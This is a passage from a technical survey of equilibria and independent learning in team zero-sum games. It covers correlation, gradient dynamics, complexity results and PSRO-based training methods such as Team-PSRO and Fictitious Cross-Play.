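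With a shared coin, the teammates always match each other and match the opponent half the time, so they earn 0.5 on average, whatever the opponent does. If the teammates randomise separately, the opponent picks whichever side they are less likely to agree on, so they can guarantee an average of only 0.25.

An ordinary equilibrium can give the team even less. Suppose both teammates always play tails and the opponent always plays heads. The team earns nothing, and one teammate switching to heads wouldn't help, because its partner's penny wouldn't match. The opponent has no reason to change either. If both teammates switched, they would earn 1. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) uses this kind of game to show that the team-maxmin value can be infinitely many times the value of the worst Nash equilibrium, even with two teammates, two actions each and payoffs of only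 0 and 1.

They also define the *price of uncorrelation*, the ratio of what a team can guarantee with a shared draw to what it can guarantee without one. It is 2 in the game with three pennies. Now let $n$ be the number of players, including the single adversary, and give each of them $m$ actions. If the team again earns 1 only when everybody's actions match, it can guarantee $1/m$ with a shared draw and $1/m^{n-1}$ without, so the ratio is

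$$m^{n-2}.$$

For five teammates with ten actions each, that is 10,000.

Basilico and colleagues prove that the ratio is never higher than this when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Their proof constructs separate strategies from the correlated one. One teammate plays each action as often as under the correlated strategy, and the others choose evenly among the actions they sometimes use under it. If the correlated team plays a joint action with probability $P$, the separate players play it with probability at least $P/m^{n-2}$. Since no payoff is negative, they keep at least $1/m^{n-2}$ of the reward. Schulman and Vazirani reach the same fraction with different separate strategies. They also show that the obvious conversion, in which every player keeps its own frequencies from the correlated strategy, has no such guarantee.

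The typical loss may be much smaller. Basilico and colleagues generated random games with three to five players, 100 for each combination of team size and number of actions. They divided the exact value of correlated strategies by the value of the best separate strategies their solver found. In three-player games, the average ratio approached about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. This may overestimate the loss, because better separate strategies may exist. The ratio grew with the number of players but stayed close to 1 even with five.

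Random games may be a poor guide to the games people want to play, however. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and players have many actions, the payoffs average out, and players who choose uniformly at random earn about 0.5 whatever the adversary does. Since no payoff exceeds 1, the ratio cannot be much above 2. Games that reward precise coordination are different. Basilico and colleagues also tested Bertrand oligopoly, a model of price competition, and there correlation seemed to become more important as players gained more actions.

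A ratio also depends on where the payoff scale starts, so payoffs must be restricted to between 0 and 1. In the rock-paper-scissors game, with 0 for a loss, 1/2 for a tie and 1 for a win, a team can guarantee 0.5 with a shared random draw and about 0.42 without one. The price of uncorrelation against a single adversary is therefore 1.18, close to the average for random games. Yet without a shared random draw, the team cannot reach the global equilibrium in this game. When the price of uncorrelation is small, a team loses little by playing the best separate strategies, but learners may still fail to find them.

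### A single player who forgets

The same difficulty arises for a single player with a poor memory. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, replace each team with one coordinator that makes all its members' decisions. At each decision, the coordinator has only the information that the member it is deciding for would have. In the rock-paper-scissors game, it chooses for player 1, forgets that choice, and then chooses for player 2.

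A player that can forget what it knew or did earlier has *imperfect recall*. If such a coordinator randomises afresh at each decision, its choices are independent, like those of separate teammates. If it instead draws a complete plan at random before the game and follows it, its two choices can be correlated, so it can play equal thirds.

By Kuhn's theorem, a player that remembers everything can randomise at each decision and get the same effect as drawing a whole plan in advance, because it remembers what it has already done. A team lacks this memory because each member knows only its own choices and observations. The team therefore acts like a single player with imperfect recall. Conversely, any two-player zero-sum game with imperfect recall becomes a team game if a different player makes each decision.

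In games with several moves, teammates can also use correlation to hide information from an opponent. Carminati and colleagues describe a game in which only player 1 sees a random bit. Player 1 then announces a bit to everyone. Player 2, a teammate, and player 3, an opponent, each guess the original bit. The team wins if player 2 is right and player 3 is wrong.

If player 1 always tells the truth, player 3 learns the bit too, but if player 1 announces a random bit, player 2 learns nothing. Without a shared coin, the value of the game to the team is −1/2. If the teammates share a coin, they can agree that player 1 will tell the truth after heads and lie after tails. Player 2 is then always right, while player 3 can only guess and is wrong half the time, which raises the value to 0.

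Ex ante correlation does not let teammates share what they learn during play. Suppose a third teammate in the pennies game sees the opponent's penny but has no penny of its own. If it could tell the others what it saw, the team would win every time. With only a shared coin, the team wins half the time, and with neither, a quarter of the time. Celli and Gatti prove that the corresponding losses can grow without limit in larger games, though the losses were extremely small in the random games they generated.

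### When the team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation is the right target

For a team whose members can share a private random draw, the natural target is the team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation (TMECor). It gives the team at least as high a payoff as any strategy without a shared draw could guarantee. In a game with a single simultaneous move, a linear program can find it, although the number of joint actions in the program grows exponentially with team size. In sequential games, finding it is NP-hard, but Carminati and colleagues prove that finding the best strategies without a shared draw is even harder under standard complexity assumptions. A developer who trains and runs all of a team's agents can provide the draw by giving them the same random seed.

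*Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* accepts that TMECor gives the team a higher payoff, but argues for the ordinary Nash equilibrium when no private shared randomness is available. A source of shared randomness may be missing or unreliable, or the opponents may be able to see it. Players may also not know in advance who shares their interests. One example is security, where several uncoordinated defenders face several uncoordinated attackers. Another is a model of evolution in which a species is a team and its genes are players that vary independently of one another. Celli and Gatti give the example of different security agencies that protect the same site but cannot share information for organisational reasons.

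These examples support the assumption that players randomise separately more strongly than they support the ordinary equilibrium, which also assumes that players change strategy only one at a time. Teammates without a shared coin can still agree in advance to change their strategies together. In the game with three pennies, two teammates stuck on tails could agree that each will toss a separate coin, which guarantees them 0.25 instead of nothing. The team-maxmin strategy is therefore the better target when teammates know one another and can plan ahead. The ordinary equilibrium fits cases where teammates cannot agree in advance, as with genes or players who do not know who is on their side.

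When two full teams play each other, their team-maxmin strategies may not form an equilibrium. If the duality gap is positive, no pair of team strategies in which teammates randomise separately is stable against joint changes, so two teams that keep improving their joint strategies will never reach a point where neither can improve. An ordinary, local equilibrium always exists, so independent learners have at least one point where they could stop.

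Even a shared draw is not enough if teammates have different interests. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, points out that a team can be treated as one player only if its members have identical rewards. In Zhang's example, two teammates each get 6 if both are cautious and 0 if both are daring. If only one is daring, that one gets 7 and the other gets 2. Being cautious together gives the highest total, 12, so a single player in control of both would choose it, but each teammate would rather be daring when the other is cautious. A device that gives each player a private recommendation can still help, but only if every player wants to follow its recommendation, and the highest total it can then achieve is 10.5.

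## When independent learning converges, and to which equilibrium

A local equilibrium always exists, but independent learners may not reach one. Their policies may keep changing, as when rock-paper-scissors players keep switching moves to beat each other. If their policies do settle, the equilibrium may be local or global.

Learners' current policies can also behave differently from the average of all the policies they have used. In a two-player zero-sum game, the current policies may cycle while the average approaches an equilibrium. The average guarantees less in a team game. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, describe the general result for one-shot games that if every player's regret vanishes, average joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a distribution over joint actions in which no player gains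 by committing beforehand to one fixed action. Always choosing 0 in the 2-against-2 game is one example.

### Why mixed equilibria repel gradient learners

Suppose every player has two actions and repeatedly moves its probability a small step in the direction that raises its own reward. At a mixed equilibrium where everyone randomises, no player wants to move. To see what happens nearby, let the vector $z$ hold each player's distance from its equilibrium probability. With a step size of $\eta$, one update changes $z$ to approximately

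$$z + \eta H z.$$

The entry $H_{ij}$ of $H$, the Jacobian of the players' gradients, measures how much player $i$'s incentive changes when player $j$ raises its probability. The diagonal entries are zero because a player's expected reward is linear in its own probability, so its incentive doesn't depend on that probability.

The eigenvalues of $H$ add up to its *trace*, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is zero. In the direction belonging to an eigenvalue $\rho$, each update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $1 + \eta\rho$, and for small steps this distance shrinks only if $\rho$ has a negative real part. Because the eigenvalues sum to zero, they cannot all have negative real parts. Either at least one has a positive real part, and the learners move away from equilibrium, or all the real parts are zero. In the second case, any eigenvalue $i\beta$ with $\beta \neq 0$ multiplies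 the distance by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2\beta^2}$, which is slightly more than 1, so the learners spiral slowly outwards.

Ordinary matching pennies belongs to the second case. The players' incentives are opposed, $H_{ij} = -H_{ji}$, which produces rotation. Teammates share a reward, so for them $H_{ij} = H_{ji}$, which can make deviations from the mixture grow. If one teammate leans towards heads and the other then prefers heads too, they push each other away from the mixture.

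*Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* defines a mixed equilibrium as *weakly stable* if fixing one randomising player on any action it uses leaves its teammates indifferent among the actions they use. It proves that if every player uses all their actions and the equilibrium isn't weakly stable, gradient learners with small enough steps converge to it only from a set of starting points with probability zero. The argument may not apply to pure equilibria, because each action's probability is already 0 or 1 and the gradient may push it against that limit. This agrees with Giannou and colleagues' result that strict equilibria attract learners and mixed ones do not.

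### A team game that defeats four standard methods

The same paper gives a variant of team matching pennies, with two players on each team, in which four methods fail. Two unanimous teams still play for one point and two divided teams still draw, but a unanimous team wins only $\omega$ from a divided one, where $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1.

Let $u_1, u_2$ be how far team A's players are from choosing heads half the time, and $v_1, v_2$ the same for team B. Team A's expected reward then simplifies to

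$$(u_1+u_2)(v_1+v_2) + 2\omega(u_1u_2 - v_1v_2).$$

The first term is matching pennies between the teams, and the second rewards agreement within each team. The only ordinary equilibrium is for all four players to toss fair coins. The eigenvalues there are $-2\omega$ (twice) and $2\omega \pm 2i$. The negative eigenvalues correspond to differences between teammates, which die out. The complex pair corresponds to each team's shared bias, which grows at rate $2\omega$ as the teams cycle through matching pennies. With $\omega = 1/2$ and very small steps, one cycle multiplies this bias by $e^\pi$, or about 23, so a bias of one percentage point grows to about 23 points.

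The first of the four methods is plain gradient learning. The other three are meant to correct for rotation. *Extra gradient* takes a trial step, measures the gradient there and applies it from the original position. *Optimistic gradient* uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, and *optimistic multiplicative weights* applies the same correction to a rule that multiplies probabilities. The correction works when there is only rotation. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the teams' common leaning by the following factors.

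| | No reward for agreement ($\omega = 0$) | $\omega = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.020 | 1.118 |
| Extra gradient | 0.981 | 1.097 |

Looking ahead turns a slow outward spiral into an inward one when $\omega = 0$, but only slows the escape when $\omega = 1/2$. By the theorem, all four methods fail to converge from almost every starting point if their step sizes are below certain limits.

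Those limits matter for extra gradient, which fails only if the step is smaller than $\omega/2$. Agreement therefore has to matter enough relative to the step size. If $\omega$ is 0.01 and the step is 0.1, the leaning shrinks by about 2% per update, and players who start near the equilibrium reach it.

Rewards that link teammates do not always cause growth either. Suppose team A's reward is $s(u_1u_2 + v_1v_2) - a(u_1v_1 + u_2v_2)$, so that team A gains when its members agree and team B gains when its members disagree. The eigenvalues are $\pm\sqrt{s^2-a^2}$, each occurring twice. If the rivalry $a$ is stronger than the coordination $s$, the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, and extra gradient with a small step converges to the mixed equilibrium if it starts nearby, while gradient learners still spiral away.

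Averaging the policies does not reliably solve the problem. In a variant of the game that doubles the matching-pennies stakes whenever everyone on team A plays heads, the average policies of all four methods converged to points that are not Nash equilibria.

### Pulling the players back

The paper's own remedy gives each player a slowly moving estimate $\theta$ of where the equilibrium lies. The player follows its gradient as before, but a second force pulls it back towards the estimate:

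$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\big[F(z) + k(z-\theta)\big], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,p\,(z-\theta).$$

Here $F$ is the vector of all players' gradients, $k$ is negative, and $p$ is small and positive. In the team game, $-k$ must exceed $2\omega$ to overcome the outward push, but stay below $2\omega + 2/\omega$. Above that upper bound, the pull keeps the players so close to the estimate that the two drift outwards together. For $\omega = 1/2$, any $k$ between −5 and −1 works, and the paper's experiment with $k = -1.1$ and $p = 0.3$ converged.

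The guarantee holds only when learning starts near the equilibrium, and choosing $k$ requires some knowledge of the eigenvalues there. The simple version also fails when an eigenvalue is real and positive, because the lower and upper limits on the pull then coincide. A team that faces fixed opponents at an unstable mixture has such eigenvalues. This failure may be desirable, since the team could earn more by leaving the mixture.

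Even if independent learning converged in this game, the teams would be at a local equilibrium. If team B's players toss separate coins, team A earns $\omega/2$ per game by always choosing heads together, and team B can gain the same amount when team A's players toss separate coins. Team exploitability at the only ordinary equilibrium is therefore $\omega$. It would fall to zero if each team shared a coin.

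### Games with a potential

Cycling cannot occur if all the players are, in effect, increasing the same function. This is the case in a *potential game*, which has a function $\Phi$ such that whenever one player alone changes policy, its reward changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. The simplest example is a team that faces fixed opponents, where $\Phi$ is the team's reward.

Each player's gradient is then the slope of $\Phi$ in that player's own direction, so when all players take a small step at once, together they move one step uphill on $\Phi$. They stop where no player can raise $\Phi$ alone by a small change. Because each player's reward is linear in its own probabilities, no large change by one player helps there either, so the stopping point is a local equilibrium, though not necessarily the highest one. In Zhu, Jin and colleagues' three-action game, independent learners that start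 at random climb to a reward of 0 although 3 is available.

A *Markov potential game* has the same property for long-run rewards in a game whose situation changes as the players act. A player's long-run reward is no longer linear in its own policy, but when its partners' policies are fixed, the player faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Policy gradients can still find the best solution if training visits every situation often enough. *NePPO* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) lists potential games, zero-sum games and fully cooperative games as the restricted classes in which multi-agent learning algorithms have guarantees of reaching an equilibrium. For potential games, the guaranteed equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among individual players, and so a local one.

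The idea extends to games that only nearly have a potential. Suppose $\Phi$ predicts every player's gain from a solo change to within $\alpha$. If players treat $\Phi$ as a common reward and reach an equilibrium, then no player can gain more than $\alpha$ in the real game by changing strategy alone. Competition quickly makes this bound useless. In matching pennies, four successive solo switches, each worth 2 points to the player who makes it, lead back to the starting point. $\Phi$ must also return to its starting value, so it is off by at least 2 points on at least one switch. The bound then rules nothing out, because no player can gain more than 2 points by switching anyway. NePPO uses a weaker test, which compares $\Phi$ with the real rewards only around the policy obtained from $\Phi$, and some games without a potential pass it.

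### A team against one adversary

The best guarantee for simple gradient steps in a competitive team game applies when a team faces a single opponent. Anagnostides and colleagues gave an algorithm in 2023 in which, each round, the opponent plays a best response to the team's current policies and each teammate takes a small gradient step against that response. After a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$ times a polynomial in the size of the game, the team reaches a point where its members' small steps hardly improve its worst-case reward.

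That point doesn't yet include a suitable strategy for the adversary. The adversary's latest best response may give some teammate a reason to change strategy, so a linear program finds a mixed strategy for the adversary that gives no teammate such a reason. The result is an equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$. Learning cannot cycle here because the two sides move at different speeds. The adversary always responds fully, so the team has a fixed objective, its worst-case reward. A smoothed version of this objective improves by at least a fixed amount in every round until the algorithm stops.

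The equilibrium is again local. In the game with three pennies, the algorithm can stay at the equilibrium where both teammates always play tails and the team earns nothing. If either teammate randomises even slightly, the steps lead away from this equilibrium. The only other stopping points are both teammates always playing heads and both flipping fair coins, which guarantees the team 0.25. Random starting policies are therefore enough to reach the fair-coin equilibrium in this small game. No comparable guarantee exists in general, because finding the best strategies that teammates can play without a shared draw is NP-hard.

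### Learning as a team through inertia

One family of learning rules takes teams close to a global equilibrium without a central program choosing their joint actions. *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* combines two older ideas. Each player responds to the average of the opposing teams' past *joint* actions, as in fictitious play, and to what its teammates did in the last round.

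In every round, one randomly chosen member of each team may change its action while the others repeat theirs, a property called *inertia*. The chosen player picks each action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{u(a)/\tau}$, where $u(a)$ is its expected reward from $a$ and the *temperature* $\tau$ sets how often it picks an inferior action.

Against fixed opponents, a team that follows this rule plays each joint action $a$ for a share of the time proportional to $e^{U(a)/\tau}$, where $U(a)$ is the team's reward and $\tau$ is the temperature. The joint action with the highest reward gets the largest share, even if its individual actions do badly when the partner chooses something else. In Zhu, Jin and colleagues' game, the team plays (A,A) about 83% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at 0.5. Relative overgeneralisation disappears because each player responds to the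 partner's actual last action rather than to an average over everything the partner might do.

A lower temperature improves the final result but makes it take longer to reach. To get from (B,B) to (A,A), one player has to choose A while its partner still plays B, at an expected reward of −6, and the partner has to be the next to revise. By direct calculation, this takes about 1,600 rounds at a temperature of 1, about 650,000 at 0.5 and about $5 \times 10^{26}$ at 0.1.

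When several teams use the rule at once, the paper proves that the average joint actions end up with a combined team gain of at most

$$\tau \log |A|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of joint actions of all the players together. In a two-team zero-sum game, this gain is team exploitability. In the rock-paper-scissors game with interchangeable players, $|A|$ is 16, so at a temperature of 0.1 the bound is 0.28. Teams whose players randomise independently cannot get below 0.31, so the bound is already slightly better than anything they could achieve. For a single move by 22 football players with 19 actions each, it is about $65\tau$.

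The proof divides time into long blocks and compares actual play with an imaginary version in which beliefs about the opponents stay fixed within each block. Beliefs change ever more slowly, so the difference between the two vanishes, and each team has time to find a nearly optimal joint reply. The teams then behave like single players in ordinary fictitious play, apart from a bounded error.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

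- Within each team, a common potential tracks the members' rewards, and the teams' potentials sum to zero.
- With more than two teams, the potentials and rewards must be sums of terms that each involve only two teams. *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* adds this condition only beyond two teams, because two teams satisfy it automatically.
- Every player can work out its own reward for each action, sees its teammates' last actions and sees the joint actions of the other teams that affect its reward.
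- Players start with the same beliefs and give new observations the same, gradually shrinking weight.

If teammates cannot arrange to revise one at a time, each can revise independently with probability $\delta$. This adds an error that vanishes as $\delta$ goes to zero. The paper proves no rate of convergence for either version.

The simulations ran for up to a million rounds, mostly at a temperature of 0.1. With two teams of four, both versions came close to a global equilibrium, while multiplicative weights and ordinary smoothed fictitious play did not. Teams that chose their joint action as a single player were fastest, followed by teams split into two coordinated pairs, then teams of four separate players. The penalties in these games were evidently much easier to overcome than the −6 penalty above.

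The average of joint play over time converges, but at any moment the team is predictable. In the rock-paper-scissors game, a team that has just played Rock can only play Rock or Paper next, because only one player changes at a time. An opponent that noticed this would answer with Paper, which beats Rock and ties with Paper, so it would never lose. Opponents who respond only to long-run averages miss the pattern. To play the average mixture against a more observant opponent, the team would have to sample a joint action from it before each game, which again requires a shared random draw.

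### Learning through supervisors

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Team Orchestration via Supervisor Networks*, remove the requirement that players see the other teams' actions, so each player sees only its own team's. Intermediaries called supervisors each receive the joint actions of some teams, keep running averages of them and estimate the rest by averaging their neighbours' estimates. Players then follow the Team-Fictitious Play rule using the beliefs their supervisor supplies.

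If every team reports to at least one supervisor and the supervisors' network is connected over every window of $B$ rounds, the errors in the supervisors' beliefs vanish. With the same conditions on step sizes as before, the final bound is again $\tau \log|A|$, so incomplete observation does not worsen the long-run bound, though convergence may take much longer. One part of the bound on the errors decays by a constant factor per round. With five supervisors whose network is connected in every round, this part takes about 190,000 rounds to fall by a factor of $e$. That figure is a worst case, and the errors may shrink much faster on actual networks.

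An extended version deals with teams that sometimes lie to their supervisors. Supervisors check reports at random, using tests that can be wrong, and stop using a team's reports once too many have failed. The method requires lying teams to fail checks more often than honest ones, and it bounds only the honest teams' possible gains. Supervisors never choose anyone's actions, but the arrangement adds communication that purely independent learners lack.

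### When local and global equilibria coincide

In some games independent learners don't need any of this, because every local equilibrium is global. The simplest are games with one player on each team.

A more useful case is a team whose members contribute separately. Suppose that for any fixed behaviour $b$ of the opponents, the reward of a team of $N$ players is

$$U(a_1,\dots,a_N,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(a_i,b).$$

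The contributions may depend on the opponents in any way, but not on teammates. When the whole team changes from $a$ to $a'$, it gains

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[f_i(a'_i,b) - f_i(a_i,b)\big],$$

and each term is what player $i$ would gain by changing alone. At a local equilibrium no term is positive, so neither is the sum. Averaging over random choices preserves the argument. If it applies to both teams, every local equilibrium is global.

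The condition also removes the other obstacles. An action's advantage no longer depends on what the partners do, so relative overgeneralisation cannot occur. The team's average reward depends only on how often each member plays each action, so the team loses nothing when its members randomise independently. A team's regret is the sum of its members' regrets, so if every player has vanishing regret, each team does too. When both teams' rewards separate in this way, the players' average policies approach a global equilibrium, just as in a two-player game, although their current policies may still cycle.

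When both teams have at least one 1, every 1 is worth a point, so Xu and colleagues' game satisfies the condition. Without its special rules for teams that choose no 1s, all-1 would be the global equilibrium. Those rules create both the better equilibrium and the trap. Without its exceptional payoff of 2, the 2-against-2 game is also separable, and always choosing 0 is globally optimal.

If the team's reward is always within $\delta$ of a separable one, the team can gain at most $2\delta(N+1)$ by changing together at a local equilibrium. A solo change that gains nothing in the real game gains at most $2\delta$ in the separable one, so $N$ such changes gain at most $2\delta N$ there, and converting back to the real game adds at most $2\delta$. In the game where the four methods failed, $\delta$ is $\omega/2$, so the bound is $3\omega$, while the true gain is $\omega/2$.

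Continuous actions allow a third case. Let two teammates pick numbers $x$ and $y$ and earn

$$-x^2 - y^2 - 2cxy.$$

At (0,0) neither player gains by moving alone, whatever $c$ is. Moving together to $(t,-t)$ earns them $2(c-1)t^2$, which is positive when $c > 1$. If $c$ is between −1 and 1, the reward surface is a single dome with its peak at (0,0). Each player's best reply is $-c$ times its partner's number, so even when both reply at once, their distance from the optimum shrinks by a factor of $|c|$ each time.

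The same holds for larger teams with quadratic rewards if each player's own curvature outweighs the sum of its interactions with teammates, a condition called *diagonal dominance*. Any point from which no member can improve alone is then the team's optimum for the given opponents. Unlike in a matrix game, the curvature also weakens each player's incentive as it moves, so the diagonal of $H$ is negative and the trace argument against convergence no longer applies.

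### How hard local equilibria are to compute

Any learning rule that a computer can run is also an algorithm for computing the point it reaches. So if no fast algorithm can find an equilibrium in every game of some kind, no learning rule can quickly find one in all of those games either. Computer scientists have now settled whether a fast algorithm exists for finding ordinary equilibria in most two-team games.

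| Teams | Finding an ordinary equilibrium | Error at which the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| One player against one | Polynomial time | None |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | Moderately small |

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, for the same kind of reason that a Nash equilibrium always exists, though nobody knows a fast way to find one. CLS ("continuous local search") is a smaller class that includes problems such as finding a point where gradient descent stops. A problem is complete for a class if it is one of the hardest problems in that class.

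In 2023, Anagnostides and colleagues proved the hardness result for a team against one adversary when the team may be large. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) shows that two teammates are enough. Its proof uses the adversary to force the two to play alike. The hardness appears only when the error must be exponentially small, so it does not conflict with the gradient method that needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds.

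Anagnostides and colleagues proved their 2026 result for two full teams even for errors that shrink only polynomially with the size of the game. Therefore, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm for this case can run in time polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$. Whether a larger, constant error makes the problem easy is still open.

They also proved hardness for games in which the reward is a sum of terms that each involve only two players. If every pair consists of opponents, the reward is separable for both teams and linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly. The difficulty therefore comes from the terms that link teammates, which also make local equilibria differ from global ones.

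A version of the result also applies to self-play, where both teams use the same policy and so can converge only to a symmetric profile. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2025 that finding a symmetric equilibrium is PPAD-complete in symmetric games between teams of three. For symmetric min-max problems in general, under the same assumption about PPAD, no procedure in which both sides run the same algorithm can always converge in polynomial time.

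The 2026 paper uses its hardness result to explain why standard methods fail in games such as team matching pennies. That explanation cannot be right for team matching pennies, because its equilibrium is easy to write down, with each of the four players flipping a fair coin. The methods fail there because of the eigenvalues. The hardness result explains why no repair can be both fast and reliable in all two-team games. It concerns the worst case, so learners may still converge quickly in a particular game.

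The result doesn't make the global equilibrium harder to reach than the local one, and in small teams the global equilibrium can be easier to compute. If teammates can share a random draw, a linear program can find it, because coordinating their randomness removes the products of teammates' probabilities that make the ordinary equilibrium hard to compute. The program is small when the teams are small. With two players a side and 19 actions each, each team has only 361 joint actions. The advantage shrinks as teams grow, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size.

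## Training methods meant to reach the global equilibrium

The linear program that finds a global equilibrium requires a list of every joint action, which is too long for any computer to store for a game like football. Training methods for such games instead use a small set of learned policies. The methods differ mainly in which opponents a team trains against and how its members search for a better joint reply.

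### PSRO with team best responses

In self-play the opponents change whenever the learners do. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) removes this obstacle by training against opponents that stand still. It stores a population of joint policies and a table of the average result when any two of them meet. Starting from one random policy, it repeats four steps:

1. It plays the newest policy against all the stored ones and adds the results to the table.
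2. A rule called the *meta-solver* turns the table into a mixture, that is, a probability for each stored policy.
3. A new team trains against opponents from this mixture, with one random draw per game.
4. The new team's joint policy joins the population.

A Nash meta-solver uses an equilibrium of the table. A uniform meta-solver gives every stored policy the same weight, which makes PSRO a form of fictitious play, as Xu and colleagues note. PSRO returns the population and its mixture, and a team draws one joint policy from that mixture before each game.

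Suppose step 3 always finds an exact team best response and the meta-solver computes a Nash equilibrium. If the new policy earns no more against the mixture than the mixture earns against itself, then no joint policy does, and in a symmetric game the mixture is a global equilibrium. Otherwise, the new policy was not already in the population. A finite game has finitely many pure joint policies, so the process can add only finitely many and must end at a global equilibrium.

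In Xu and colleagues' game with three players a side, PSRO takes three rounds. If each player initially chooses 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, the best joint reply is all-1, which earns 0.94. The mixture then puts all its weight on all-1, and the best reply to that is all-0, which earns 1.5. All-0 beats both earlier policies, and no reply to it earns more than 0, so PSRO stops there.

Each new team has to start from scratch. If the second-round team started as a copy of all-1, any player that switched alone would lose the team a point, so the team would never change. Players who begin by choosing at random still use both actions, so they can discover that 0 is rewarded when their partners choose it too. The drawback is that every new team has to relearn the basic skills, such as dribbling and passing in football, before it can look for a weakness in its opponents.

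PSRO may also need a very large number of rounds. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues consider meta-solvers that use only the table of stored policies. For any such meta-solver, starting policy and number $n$, they construct a symmetric game with $n$ pure strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. The result also applies to teams, because a team's reward can depend on its joint action in any way. A team of eleven players with two actions each has 2,048 joint actions, so some game between two such teams takes at least 2,047 rounds, even with perfect best responses.

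Zhang and colleagues propose training several candidate policies in each round, against different mixtures. They keep the candidate whose addition lets the population form the least exploitable mixture. They measure exploitability by training further best responses in the full game, so in a team game their method would depend even more heavily on how well a team can learn a joint reply.

### Team-PSRO with shared policies

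Team-PSRO keeps the PSRO loop and trains each new policy with MAPPO, using one network for all teammates. This makes a team best response easier to compute, because the network and the set of policies to search do not grow with the team. Sharing a network also changes which improvements training can find. Liu and colleagues describe the point where Team-PSRO stops as an equilibrium that rules out gains only from changes that all members of a team make identically.

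When ten players all choose 1, there are 1,023 ways for some or all of them to switch to 0. In ten of these, a single player switches. Only the switch by all ten players is profitable, and a method that directly compared the shared policies "always 1" and "always 0" would find it immediately.

MAPPO, however, changes probabilities gradually. When all members choose 0 with the same probability $p$, the slope of the team's reward in $p$ is the sum of each member's gain from raising only its own probability of choosing 0. For identical players, this sum has the same sign as each player's own gain. A shared policy trained against a fixed all-1 team therefore returns to all-1 below the same threshold as independent learners. Team-PSRO can thus fail to find all-0 even though its shared policy can represent it. A shared policy also cannot represent joint actions in which members take different roles.

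### Fictitious Cross-Play

Xu and colleagues designed Fictitious Cross-Play to train against fixed opponents, as PSRO does, without starting from scratch each round. It trains two policies side by side in each round and saves a copy of both at the end. The *main policy* is meant to approach the global equilibrium, while the *counter policy* is trained to beat the main policy's saved copies.

| | Starting point in each round | Opponents |
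|---|---|---|
| Main policy | Its own version from the previous round | Itself with probability $\eta$, otherwise a saved main or counter policy |
| Counter policy | Random, or an early, half-trained copy | Saved main policies only |

The fraction $\eta$ balances speed against safety. At $\eta = 1$ the main policy trains by self-play alone and never trains against a counter policy. At $\eta = 0$ all opponents are fixed, as in PSRO, but the main policy keeps what it has already learned. Xu and colleagues use 0.2 by default.

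When the population is large, the method chooses opponents by score instead of solving the table for an equilibrium. The main policy's opponents are scored by how often they beat it, so it faces the hardest ones most often. The counter policy's opponents are scored by their win rate against it multiplied by their loss rate. An evenly matched opponent scores 0.25, while one that wins 99% of games scores about 0.01, so a counter policy that is still a beginner mostly meets opponents near its own level.

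The game of three shows how a counter policy gets the main policy out of a local equilibrium. Suppose the main policy has settled at all-1 and a counter policy has found all-0. All-0 beats all-1 every time, while older copies of all-1 only draw, so the scoring gives all-0 most of the games against saved policies. Suppose for simplicity that it gets all of them. A main player that switches to 0 alone then gains 1.3 in these games and loses 1 in self-play. With $\eta = 0.2$, its average gain is

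$$0.8 \times 1.3 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.84.$$

Each player now has an incentive to make alone a change that used to require all three. If the players change their policies together and $\eta$ is below about 0.49, this incentive stays positive until they reach all-0. With a higher $\eta$, and so more self-play, the main policy stalls before reaching all-0.

Whether the main policy leaves the local equilibrium depends on the game. In this example, its players could move away from all-1 one at a time because of the payoffs against all-0. In a game where replying to the counter policy requires players to change their actions together, the main policy could remain at the local equilibrium. The final mixture would still be better than the main policy alone, since it includes policies from both populations.

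Generalized Fictitious Cross-Play, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, divides the training in the same way. The main policy learns from its own copies and from the counter population, and the counter policies learn best responses to the main policy's saved copies. Both versions rely on the counter policy to find the joint improvement. If the counter policy also ends at all-1, the main policy never trains against anything that would move it away from all-1.

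### Teammates that update in turn

*Sequential-PSRO*, by Liu and colleagues, and *Heterogeneous-PSRO*, from *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games*, give every player its own policy, so that teammates can take different roles. Each member of the population is a joint policy made up of these individual policies. The team draws one of these joint policies before the game, which correlates its players' actions. Once the population contains enough pure joint policies, their mixtures can produce any joint distribution. The size of each joint policy grows only in proportion to the number of players, while a full joint distribution grows exponentially.

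Separate policies can create a new problem when agents update them simultaneously. For example, the two taxis earn more when they serve different groups of passengers. If both serve the same group and each switches to the other group, they end up together again, and this can repeat forever. Updating one taxi at a time prevents this, because the second taxi takes the first one's switch into account and stays where it is.

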